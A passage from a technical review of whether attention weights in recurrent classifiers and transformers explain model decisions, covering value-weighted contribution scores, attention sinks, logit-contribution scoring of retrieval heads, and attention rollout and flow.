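Attention could rank items well by the size of their effect and still be wrong about the direction of the largest effect. The other measures of faithfulness that Liu and colleagues examined did not reveal this problem. A study that checks evidence mass only against the size of the change after removal could also miss it, because the evidence might have been pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

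### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks in its subtitle why one would use attention as an explanation when saliency methods, which score inputs by their influence on the output, already exist. It also notes that the debate mostly concerned simple LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Serrano and Smith likewise caution that attention with several heads might behave differently from what they tested. The differences between transformers and those classifiers affect some of the arguments more than others.

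It makes sense to require attention to agree with gradients or leave-one-out scores in any model, but the 2019 correlations apply only to the models that produced them. Those correlations were probably low because the encoder had mixed information from different words before attention was applied, and the same mixing happens in transformers. In a transformer's first layer, attention operates on vectors that each come from one token, much as in the encoder-free classifiers where attention did well. In later layers, it operates on vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. This suggests that evidence mass should be a better guide to the use of particular tokens in early layers than in late ones, although none of the experiments on recurrent models could test that. Liu and colleagues found more violations as they stacked more layers in their LSTM and convolutional classifiers.

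It is also unclear which weights to compare when a model has several heads and layers. An LSTM classifier has one set of attention weights for each prediction, while a transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 sets at every position. The average of these weights could correlate poorly with leave-one-out scores even if the weights of a few heads agree closely with them.

Jain and Wallace's test with alternative weights is harder to apply to transformers. They could change the attention weights without changing the states, because attention was the last step before the prediction. In a transformer, changing the weights in layer 10 also changes the vectors from which layer 11 computes its queries, keys and values. If a researcher shuffles one head's weights and the output stays the same, the original weights could still have described that head's behaviour correctly, because the head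 may have been unimportant or other heads may have supplied the same information.

The algebra behind the test still holds, since a head's output on a long input doesn't determine its attention weights. But matching a classifier's single score is much easier than matching a language model's probabilities for every possible next token. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed a similar difference in Jain and Wallace's results, where shuffling the weights affected question answering on news articles far more than binary classification.

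Tests that count the removals needed to change a model's decision are less reliable when the model has many possible outputs. Serrano and Smith warn that in language modelling almost any change might flip the decision, since many next words are nearly equally likely. A researcher who removes tokens in order of attention would do better to measure the change in the answer's probability than to count removals until the most likely word changes.

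Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention weights belong to the model that produced them. This applies even more strongly to transformers, whose attention weights depend on all the computation in earlier layers. Their argument counts against offering hand-made weights as a rival explanation. Attention blocking also sets weights by hand, but the objection doesn't apply to it, because researchers who use blocking don't claim that the model would ever have produced those weights.

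The results of Pruthi and colleagues include a transformer, so having many heads and layers does not prevent misleading attention weights. In their version of BERT, the chosen tokens could not pass information to the rest of the text. An ordinary language model lacks this restriction, so it has more ways to use a passage without attending to it directly. The objection about sign applies to any model with softmax attention, and Liu and colleagues found violation rates of about 40% in LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images.

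### What later papers made of the debate

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues reviewed the papers that followed Jain and Wallace's exchange with Wiegreffe and Pinter in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), they concluded that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends heavily on the language task. The 2024 paper adds that no theoretical result had settled the question for either side.

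More recent work still cites the 2019 papers but draws different lessons from them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a court case and uses attention to show which sentences mattered. It agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, and tests the highlighted sentences by removing them and checking whether the prediction changes. This test comes much closer to measuring use than attention weights alone, but it can miss a sentence the model used if the same content appears elsewhere in the case.

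*Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) describes an English and Hindi dialogue system that cites its sources. It calls attention a useful but imperfect signal under certain conditions. It visualises attention on the source passages to study how they influence the replies, and also uses methods that attribute the output to individual tokens. The paper therefore still reads attention in the way Jain and Wallace criticised, but notes that this reading is disputed.

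Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat the debate as largely resolved. They think attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, but that researchers need to test those hypotheses by intervening on the model. This position is reasonable, but they simplify the earlier papers. They say that Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness through comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how the output changes when a researcher removes the important parts of the input or keeps only those parts. But Jacovi and Goldberg attribute both measures to other researchers and leave a formal definition of faithfulness as an open problem. Kadem and Zheng also credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with the conclusion that causal intervention is necessary. Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly proposed ways of retraining models, and said that whether attention is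 an explanation depends on the kind of explanation people want.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still describes the question as contested in 2026. It objects that the earlier work mostly studied encoder classifiers and relied on how sensitive predictions were to changed attention weights. Its experiments use text-generating models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They first confirm that an intervention has moved 16–24% of the attention mass, then test whether the model's behaviour changes in the direction the shift would predict.

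## Why equal weights can make unequal contributions

One classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained gave pronouns almost no weight but compensated with much longer pronoun vectors. Any attention head can do something similar, because a weight affects the output only through the value vector it multiplies.

The output matrix $W_O$ has a separate block of columns for each head. Applying a head's block to a value vector gives the projected value $\tilde v_j = W_O^{(h)} v_j$, which is as wide as the residual stream. At position $i$ the head adds

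$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j$$

to the residual stream. The contribution of token $j$ is the vector $\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j$, and evidence mass counts only the $\alpha_{ij}$.

According to *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026), reading attention weights as contributions assumes that all the projected values have about the same length and point in about the same direction as the output.

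Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose projected value has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose projected value has length 3. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.3, so the second token contributes more than three times as much as the first, although it has only a ninth of the weight.

Differences in direction can matter even more. Suppose tokens A, B and C have weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and projected values of (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). A contributes (0.9, 0) and B contributes (−0.9, 0), which cancel, so the head's output is (0, 0.1), all from C. If A and B are the evidence tokens, the evidence mass is 0.90, but together they add nothing to the output.

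Cunningham and Cirone compared weights, lengths and directions across all layers and heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B, and neither assumption held. The projected values of tokens with the same weight varied widely in length and direction, especially at weights below 0.2. The cosine of the angle between a projected value and the output averaged about 0.01, but the assumption about direction requires it to be close to 1. Tokens with more attention had a weak tendency to have shorter values (correlation of −0.29 on a log scale).

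### Correcting for length and direction

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the simplest correction in 2020, in *Attention is not only a weight*. They multiplied each weight by the length of its projected value:

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert.$$

This gives the right lengths of 0.09 and 0.3 in the two-token example. But it doesn't account for direction, so A and B each score 0.9 and C scores only 0.1.

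Ferrando and colleagues took direction into account by measuring distance. As Cunningham and Cirone describe it, their measure is

$$d_{ij} = \lVert o_i - \tilde v_j\rVert_1,$$

which adds up the absolute differences between the output and the projected value in every component. The trouble is that a distance doesn't distinguish support from opposition. If a head splits its attention equally between two one-component values, 3 and −1, its output is 1. Both values are 2 away from the output, although one raises it and the other lowers it.

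Cunningham and Cirone propose the contribution weight, which measures how much of the output a token supplies along the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j).$$

Contribution weights sum to one, as attention weights do, but a single one can be negative or greater than one. In the two-token example they depend strongly on the angle between the projected values:

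| Angle between the projected values | Token with attention 0.9, length 0.1 | Token with attention 0.1, length 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 180° | −0.43 | 1.43 |

For a layer with several heads, $o_i$ can be the sum of all the heads' outputs, and the contribution weights then sum to one over all heads and tokens together. A head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream gets almost no weight, whereas an average of attention weights counts every head equally.

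A token with a contribution weight of zero can still affect the model's output. Tokens A and B both have a contribution weight of zero here, but setting A's value to zero would change the output from (0, 0.1) to (−0.9, 0.1).

To test whether contribution weights identify important tokens, Cunningham and Cirone scored each token in each head by its average contribution to later positions. They set the projected values of the highest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. They also removed the lowest-scoring tokens, which should do little harm. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, contribution weights did better than attention weights and length-corrected weights at every removal rate, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Attention weights did worst, and adding direction improved the results more than adding length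 did.

Some of this advantage is expected, because the intervention removes terms from the same sum that contribution weights describe. The changes still had to pass through all the later layers to affect the prediction, so the test isn't circular. But it ranked tokens only by the size of their contribution weights, so it doesn't check the sign.

Cunningham and Cirone also measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor accounts for in LLaMA-3.1-8B on ordinary web text. The figures below are values of $R^2$, the proportion of variance that a linear fit explains.

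| Factor or product of factors | First token | All other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| attention weight × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

Evidence is rarely the first token, so for evidence tokens the attention weight alone explains a little under half of the variance, which makes it a useful but rough guide. The cosine also depends on how much of the output a token supplies, because a token that supplies most of the output must point in nearly the same direction as the output.

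A token can dominate a layer's output without making the right answer more likely. To measure its effect on the answer, researchers project its contribution onto the answer's output direction. The model scores each possible next token $y$ by multiplying the final residual stream, after normalisation, by a vector $u_y$. The resulting score is the token's logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The direct contribution of position $j$ to the answer's logit is therefore approximately

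$$\phi_{ij} = u_y^\top(\alpha_{ij}\,\tilde v_j).$$

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates the difference with two heads that read the words "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". Head A gives the words a weight of 0.30 but adds a vector perpendicular to the answer's direction, so its $\phi$ is about zero. Head B gives them a weight of only 0.08 but raises the answer's logit by 1.3.

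### Attention sinks

Attention sinks violate the assumption of equal lengths more than any other tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a common explanation for them, which is that a head's softmax weights over the tokens must sum to one even when no token is relevant to the query. The learned sink logits in gpt-oss remove this constraint.

Such a head can still add almost nothing to the residual stream if it attends to a token with a very small value. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies language models that generate text by diffusion instead of from left to right, derives this from the triangle inequality:

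$$\lVert o_i\rVert \le \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert.$$

If an attention sink has a value vector of length 0.1 and gets 0.95 of the weight, and no other value vector is longer than 1, the output's length is at most 0.145.

The causal mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so a head's output there is a single value vector, while its output at every later position is a mixture of value vectors. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) argues that this lack of mixing in early layers helps turn the first position into a sink, whichever token is there.

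In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured the lengths of sink values in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. In each model, the median sink value was between 0.05 and 0.30 times as long as a typical value in the same head. At a relative length of 0.10, a sink with a weight of 0.60 contributes about as much as an ordinary token with a weight of 0.06. Even so, in a large group of heads that they call Mixers, the sink was the largest contributor more often than any other position.

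Estimates of the share of attention that goes to sinks depend on the model and on what counts as a sink. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from novels and defined sinks broadly. Cunningham and Cirone counted only the first token, as did Qiu and colleagues, whose results Rizwan and colleagues report.

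| Model | What counts as a sink | Average share of attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | start marker, first 64 positions, newlines, any token with over 5% of a passage's attention | 59.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | first token | 70.8% |
| a model with 15 billion parameters | first token | 46.7% |

The share varies widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In Mistral-7B it was 84% in layer 2 but between 35% and 39% in layers 0 and 13. In one layer of the 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 83%. Qiu and colleagues reduced that model's average to 4.8% by adding an input-dependent gate to each head's output, but Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in their much smaller models.

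In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's share falls from 70.8% to 14.2% when Cunningham and Cirone use contribution weights instead of attention weights. They print the same figures for the three-billion-parameter model, so one of the rows may be a copying error. For the one-billion-parameter model, the share falls from 63.2% to 24.3%.

Even a small contribution from a sink can matter. As Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They think this happens because sink values point slightly against other values, with a cosine of about −0.2, and so cancel some of the noise that builds up from many small weights. Mudarisov and colleagues found cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 in all five of their models.

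This opposition affects how a head's output shrinks as the sink takes more weight. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's weight, $\tilde v_1$ its projected value and $\hat w$ the average of the other values, weighted by the attention they receive. The output is $\alpha\tilde v_1 + (1-\alpha)\hat w$, so its length is

$$\lVert o_i\rVert = \sqrt{\alpha^2\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\langle\tilde v_1,\hat w\rangle + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert\hat w\rVert^2}.$$

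If $\hat w$ has length 1, the sink's value vector has length 0.2, and their cosine is −0.2, the output reaches its minimum length of 0.185 at a sink weight of 0.93. At a weight of 1, its length is 0.2. The vectors' partly opposite directions make little difference to the length here, and most of the shrinking comes from the sink's short value vector.

Sinks also matter because they keep weight off other tokens. Suppose a sink with a value vector of zero holds 0.9 of the weight, and another token, with a value vector of length 3, holds 0.1. The sink adds nothing to the output, but if a researcher blocks attention to it, softmax moves all the weight to the other token, and the output's length grows from 0.3 to 3.

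Oskin tried something similar on two layers of Mistral-7B. Spreading each head's sink weight evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the head off. When Cunningham and Cirone allowed sinks to be removed in their test, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately.

Since sinks hold around half of the attention or more in these models, excluding them can greatly change evidence mass. If $\sigma_i$ is the total weight on sinks and none of the evidence tokens is a sink, excluding the sinks and rescaling gives

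$$m'_i = \frac{m_i}{1-\sigma_i}.$$

In Mistral-7B, content words at least 65 tokens back received 18.4% of the attention that didn't go to sinks, but only 7.4% of all attention.

Excluding sinks can reverse the order of two heads, as described earlier, and the reversed order can be misleading. Suppose one head gives 0.95 of its attention to a sink and 0.04 to the evidence, while another gives 0.20 to a sink and 0.40 to the evidence. Excluding sinks and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives evidence masses of 0.80 and 0.50, so the first head ranks higher. But if all the evidence values have the same length, the evidence contributes a tenth as much to the first head's output as to the second's. The average evidence mass over the two heads is 0.22 with sinks and 0.65 without them, or 0.52 if the researcher adds up the weights of both heads before dividing.

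Evidence mass calculated without sinks shows which ordinary tokens a head attends to, but not how much they contribute to its output. Reporting $m_i$ and $\sigma_i$ separately lets readers calculate evidence mass with or without sinks.

Excluding sinks can also exclude evidence, depending on how a sink is defined. Under Oskin's definition, an evidence token would count as a sink if it were in the first 64 positions or drew more than 5% of a passage's attention. Cunningham and Cirone instead counted a token as a sink if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start marker's vector, which is less likely to exclude evidence by mistake.

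### Retrieval heads chosen by attention

Researchers also use attention to find the heads that retrieve information from long inputs. They hide a short passage, called the needle, in a long text and ask the model about it. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual score for these retrieval heads. As Gema and colleagues describe it, a head's score increases when the position it attends to most is inside the needle and holds the same token the model is generating.

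Attention is informative about heads that copy. Oskin selected 16 heads in Mistral-7B that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, and used them to predict that the model would repeat whatever followed the occurrence they attended to. This rule improved predictions of the model's output more than any rule that ignored attention. Rules that chose the occurrence from the text alone gave a little over half as much improvement.

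The NoLiMa benchmark requires a model to understand the needle's meaning to answer the question, so copying is not enough. A head may attend to a relevant phrase but add a different word's direction to the residual stream. Gema and colleagues report that the highest score for any head falls from 0.97 on literal copying to 0.03 on NoLiMa. They attribute the drop to the scoring rule, since the attended token rarely matches the answer.

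#### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Their alternative, Logit-Contribution Scoring or LOCOS, uses the direct contribution $\phi$ to the answer's logit. For a needle $E$ of $|E|$ tokens, let $N_t$ be the number of positions the head can read when the model generates the correct answer token $y_t$. LOCOS compares the needle's contribution with that of an average stretch of other text of the same length:

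$$\Phi_t^+ = \sum_{j\in E}\phi_{tj}, \qquad \Phi_t^- = \frac{|E|}{N_t-|E|}\sum_{j\notin E}\phi_{tj}.$$

The head's score is the average difference over the set $A$ of all correct answer tokens, taken from trials where the model's answer was mostly right:

$$S = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big(\Phi_t^+ - \Phi_t^-\big).$$

Gema and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers for a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text. The needle adds 4.7 to the answer's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the other text's contribution is 0.23, so the score is the difference, 4.47. The score therefore measures how strongly a head's support for the answer is concentrated in the needle, not the needle's share of the total support, which is only 7% in this example.

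#### Why attention can't separate some heads

The argument that attention alone can't identify these heads is short. Each projected value splits into a part along the answer's direction $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\tilde v_j = c_j u + \tilde v_j^{\perp}, \qquad c_j = \frac{u^\top\tilde v_j}{\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

The perpendicular part adds nothing to the answer's logit, so

$$\phi_{tj} = \alpha_{tj}\,\lVert u\rVert^2 c_j.$$

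Attention-based methods such as HeadKV and CompressKV, which use head scores to save memory, score each head with a weighted sum of the form $\sum_t\sum_{j\in R_t} w_j\alpha_{tj}$, where $R_t$ is a set of relevant positions and the weights $w_j$ don't depend on the head's output matrix. Two heads with identical attention but different output matrices therefore get equal scores, even though their values of $c_j$, and so their LOCOS scores, can differ.

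Evidence mass is a sum of the same kind, with $w_j = 1$ on the evidence. If two heads are identical except that one's output matrix is the negative of the other's, they have the same evidence mass, but one raises the answer's logit by as much as the other lowers it. This can happen even when heads share keys and values, as in grouped-query attention, because each head still has its own block of the output matrix.

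If $c_j$ is the same at every position, LOCOS reduces to a constant times the difference between the attention on the needle and the attention on equally long text elsewhere. Gema and colleagues say that copying heads meet this condition, but that doesn't seem right, because a head that copies the attended token adds the answer's direction only from positions that hold the answer. They assume this in their separate derivation for copying heads, where $c_j$ is close to 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. That derivation better explains why attention works on literal copying.

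#### Ablations on NoLiMa

Gema and colleagues tested the selected heads by replacing each head's query with an average query from 50 trials. The head kept its values and output matrix, but its attention no longer depended on the current query. An appendix on the code instead describes setting queries to zero, which would have much the same purpose. The researchers ran 800 new NoLiMa trials and measured ROUGE-L, which here is the proportion of the correct answer that the model reproduces in order.

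On Qwen3-8B, replacing the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.321, while replacing the top five heads by Wu's score on literal copying left it at 0.406. The difference was larger with 50 heads:

| How the 50 heads were chosen, Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- |
| no heads replaced | 0.401 |
| Wu's score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu's score on literal copying | 0.292 |
| attention on the needle minus attention on equally long text | 0.148 |
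| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS beat both versions of Wu's score in all six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families.

The comparison with needle attention is the most relevant to evidence mass, because needle attention uses the same length correction as LOCOS and differs only in leaving out the values. LOCOS was clearly better on three models. On Qwen3-32B, for example, replacing 50 heads chosen by LOCOS left a score of 0.077, compared with 0.346 for 50 chosen by needle attention. The two methods were similar on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B, needle attention was better once the number of heads reached 20, leaving a score of 0.118 compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. So attention on the evidence can find important heads, but in some models it misses many of them.

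This result may be circular, because LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing such heads should lower it. To test this, Gema and colleagues replaced the 50 heads with the most negative scores, whose support for the answer they say comes mainly from outside the needle. The NoLiMa score stayed near its original level. This only partly answers the objection, because a head whose contribution from the needle lowers the answer's logit also gets a negative score, and removing it shouldn't hurt the NoLiMa score.

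Stronger evidence comes from tasks that don't require retrieval. Replacing LOCOS heads hardly affected recall of well-known facts or simple arithmetic, so the intervention hadn't simply impaired the model overall. It reduced literal copying in five of the six models, but less than it reduced performance on NoLiMa.

#### Ablations on MuSiQue and BABILong

Gema and colleagues then replaced the same heads on two other benchmarks. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions are about where an object is after a series of movements hidden in a long story. Replacing 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

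The advantage over attention was less consistent here. Across six models and two benchmarks, replacing the heads chosen by LOCOS caused the largest drop in six of the 12 combinations. On MuSiQue, the heads chosen by Wu's score mattered more in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, perhaps because the task involves both literal copying and interpretation. On BABILong, replacing LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, while replacing Wu's heads slightly raised it in three.

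These experiments show that including values can improve the choice of heads, but they don't show that the sum of $\phi$ over the evidence measures how much a model used that evidence on a particular input. This is because LOCOS averages over many trials and the ablations remove heads rather than evidence.

### What direct contributions miss

A head can have a positive $\phi$ without making the answer more likely. If a head adds 1 to the answer's logit and 2 to a competitor's, its $\phi$ is 1, but the odds of the answer against that competitor fall by a factor of 2.7. Subtracting the competitor's output direction from the answer's before projecting would give −1 instead.

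The formula for $\phi$ also ignores what happens to a head's contribution before it reaches the output. The final normalisation rescales it, later attention heads can strengthen or cancel it, and later MLPs can transform it. For example, an early head might retrieve a clue that a later MLP uses to produce the answer. The head's contribution may be perpendicular to the answer's direction, so LOCOS would give it a score near zero even if the model depended on it.

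Gema and colleagues tried to correct for some of this with a tuned lens, a linear map for each layer trained to predict the model's final output from that layer's vectors. On Gemma-3-27B, they used it to identify two early heads that LOCOS had ranked too low. When they replaced many heads, the lens's ranking nearly matched needle attention, but replacing the heads it ranked highest did less damage than replacing those LOCOS ranked highest. The lens also can't capture what the MLPs do, because it is linear.

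Activation patching includes the effects of later layers. Gema and colleagues ran the model with the needle removed or scrambled, copied in one head's activation from a normal run, and measured how much the answer's logit rose relative to its strongest competitor's. The top ten heads by this test included only two of the top ten LOCOS heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Both methods mostly selected heads in late layers.

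On Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also picked several heads in the first layer that patching didn't. Later layers may have cancelled their contributions, or other heads may have compensated for each one individually. The results don't distinguish these explanations, so a high LOCOS score is weak evidence that a head matters by itself, though there is much stronger evidence that the top 50 matter together.

*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) follows contributions through the MLP as well, but only within one layer at a time. It uses integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes an input from a reference value to its actual value and adds up the effect on the output along the way. For each head, it multiplies a token's contribution to the head by the head's contribution to the layer's final output, then sums over heads. On BERT-base, how closely this result agreed with a direct calculation for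 the whole layer depended mainly on the reference value chosen for the attention step. A method that includes the MLP can therefore give the same token different contributions depending on the reference value.

All these measures assign contributions to positions in a given layer, so if information from the evidence has already moved to another position, they credit that position instead.

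## How evidence moves between positions across layers

Evidence mass is computed as if each attention weight went to the original token at a position, but from the second layer on, the vector at that position also holds information from other positions. Suppose an early layer copies the deadline in a contract clause to the full stop at the end of the clause. The final position can then get the deadline by attending to the full stop, with almost no weight on the words of the clause. Its evidence mass would be close to zero even though the answer depends on the clause.

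A head can also attend to a word but read something else stored at its position. GPT-2 small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues traced the heads responsible, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) summarises their findings. Some heads detect that "Bob" has occurred before and write a repetition signal at the second "Bob". Later heads attend to that position, read the signal and suppress "Bob" as an answer. An attention map shows that these later heads attend to the second "Bob", but not that they read the repetition signal there.

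### How much of a token stays at its position

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested how well tokens can be identified from their vectors at each layer of BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a map from its vectors back to the input vectors, then checked whether each output was closest to the right input vector from the same text. A linear map recovered 93% of tokens from the last of the 12 layers. The input vectors also encode position, so the map could have succeeded partly by recovering a token's position. Brunner and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because other research had found that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3.

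A token can be recoverable from a vector that mostly reflects other tokens. To measure the mixture, they computed how sensitive the vector $h_i^\ell$ at position $i$ in layer $\ell$ is to each input vector $x_j$:

$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_i^{\ell} / \partial x_j \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_i^{\ell} / \partial x_k \rVert_2}.$$

A token's median contribution to its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would have given each token 1.7%. A position's own token was still usually the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

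Brunner and colleagues therefore object to adding up the attention to one position over several layers, since the position may hold a different mixture of information in each. *LongGuard* and *LongCrafter* do this when they average evidence mass over all layers. The problem is smaller for a long passage than for a single word, because most of the mixing in BERT was between neighbouring positions, so information that leaves one evidence token often moves to another. In a model that reads from left to right, information can only move to later positions, so the words and punctuation just after the evidence are the obvious places to look for copies of its information.

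### Different weights with the same output

On long inputs, a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights, as the section on recomputation explained. Brunner and colleagues proved that this holds even when the alternative weights must be possible softmax outputs. Their proof starts from a change to the weights that leaves both the output and the sum of the weights unchanged. If the change makes any weight negative, they shrink the change until no weight is negative. Softmax weights are all above zero, so some change is always possible, though only a very small one if the head gives nearly all its weight to one token.

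One proposal is to remove the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the head's output, and call the rest effective attention. Take a head whose value vectors have a single component, and three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0 and weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The first two tokens have a combined weight of 0.7, and the output is 0.7 however that weight is divided between them. The third token adds nothing. The effective attention is 0.35, 0.35 and 0.

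Each of BERT's attention heads has 64 components, so effective attention was the same as ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens. The correlation between them fell as texts got longer. In the middle layers, BERT attends heavily to a separator token that marks the end of a sentence, but this peak in attention disappeared from the effective attention.

Effective attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. They also describe only one head in one layer, so they don't help with evidence that earlier layers have moved to other positions.

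### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start from the average attention matrix $\bar A^\ell$ of each layer's heads. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, they mix this matrix in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat A^\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A^\ell + \tfrac12 I.$$

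Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices from the first layer up to layer $\ell$:

$$R^\ell = \hat A^\ell\, \hat A^{\ell-1} \cdots \hat A^1.$$

The entry $R^\ell_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$ in layer $\ell$ that rollout attributes to input token $j$. It is calculated by multiplying the weights along each path from $j$ to $i$ and adding up the products. Each row sums to one, so adding the entries for the evidence tokens gives a multi-layer counterpart to evidence mass.

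Consider two layers and three positions: evidence E, a later word B and the final position F. In layer 1, B gives 0.9 to E and 0.1 to itself, while E and F attend only to themselves. In layer 2, F gives 0.8 to B, 0.1 to E and 0.1 to itself. The weight of F on E in the last layer is 0.10. Multiplying the attention matrices without the residual path gives

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82,$$

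because most of what F reads from B came from E. Rollout halves each of the weights 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, but E keeps a weight of 1 on itself:

$$0.4 \times 0.45 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.23.$$

| Share of F credited to | E | B | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attention in the last layer | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| plain multiplication | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| rollout | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| attention flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

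The gap between 0.82 and 0.23 comes entirely from the assumed weight of the residual path. If that weight is $\rho$ instead of one half, E's share is $0.1(1-\rho) + 0.72(1-\rho)^2$, which is 0.05 when $\rho$ is 0.8. Rollout uses one half in every layer of every model, whatever the real proportions. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, call this a drawback and cite findings that attention in BERT has a small effect compared with the residual path.

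A researcher who wants only the evidence share from rollout can compute it with fused kernels, even though rollout needs the attention of every position in the lower layers. The researcher starts with a vector $x$ that is 1 at evidence tokens and 0 elsewhere, and updates it layer by layer as $x \leftarrow \tfrac12 \bar A^\ell x + \tfrac12 x$. To get $\bar A^\ell x$, the researcher repeats the layer's fused kernel call with $x$ as the values and averages the output over heads. This takes one extra call per layer.

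### Attention flow

The other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe also share its capacity. The flow between a position and an input token is the largest total that can pass between them. In the example, the route through B carries 0.4, the smaller of its two weights (0.4 and 0.45), and the direct route carries 0.05, for a total of 0.45. Because the flow is calculated separately for each input token, the flows don't sum to one.

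Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the input length multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its comparisons for this reason.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one input token at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded the effect on the probability of the right answer. The table shows the rank correlation between these effects and each kind of attention from the classification token, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

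| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout | Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout ranked the tokens far better than the raw attention weights. But the first layer's raw weights did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. This fits the expectation, based on the recurrent classifiers discussed earlier, that attention is a better guide before layers have mixed the tokens. The task also suits these methods because the answer usually depends on one noun. On a DistilBERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, Abnar and Zuidema instead compared attention with gradients, and the last-layer correlations were only 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

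Both tests used encoders. In a decoder, every position can attend to the first token but only the last position can attend to the last token, so rollout favours early tokens. Suppose a decoder has two layers and 1,000 tokens, and each position attends equally to every token it can access. Rollout attributes 0.0024 of the final position to the first token and 0.0007 to the 500th, although every position that can attend to both gives them equal weight. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for how many tokens each position can access before applying their methods to a decoder.

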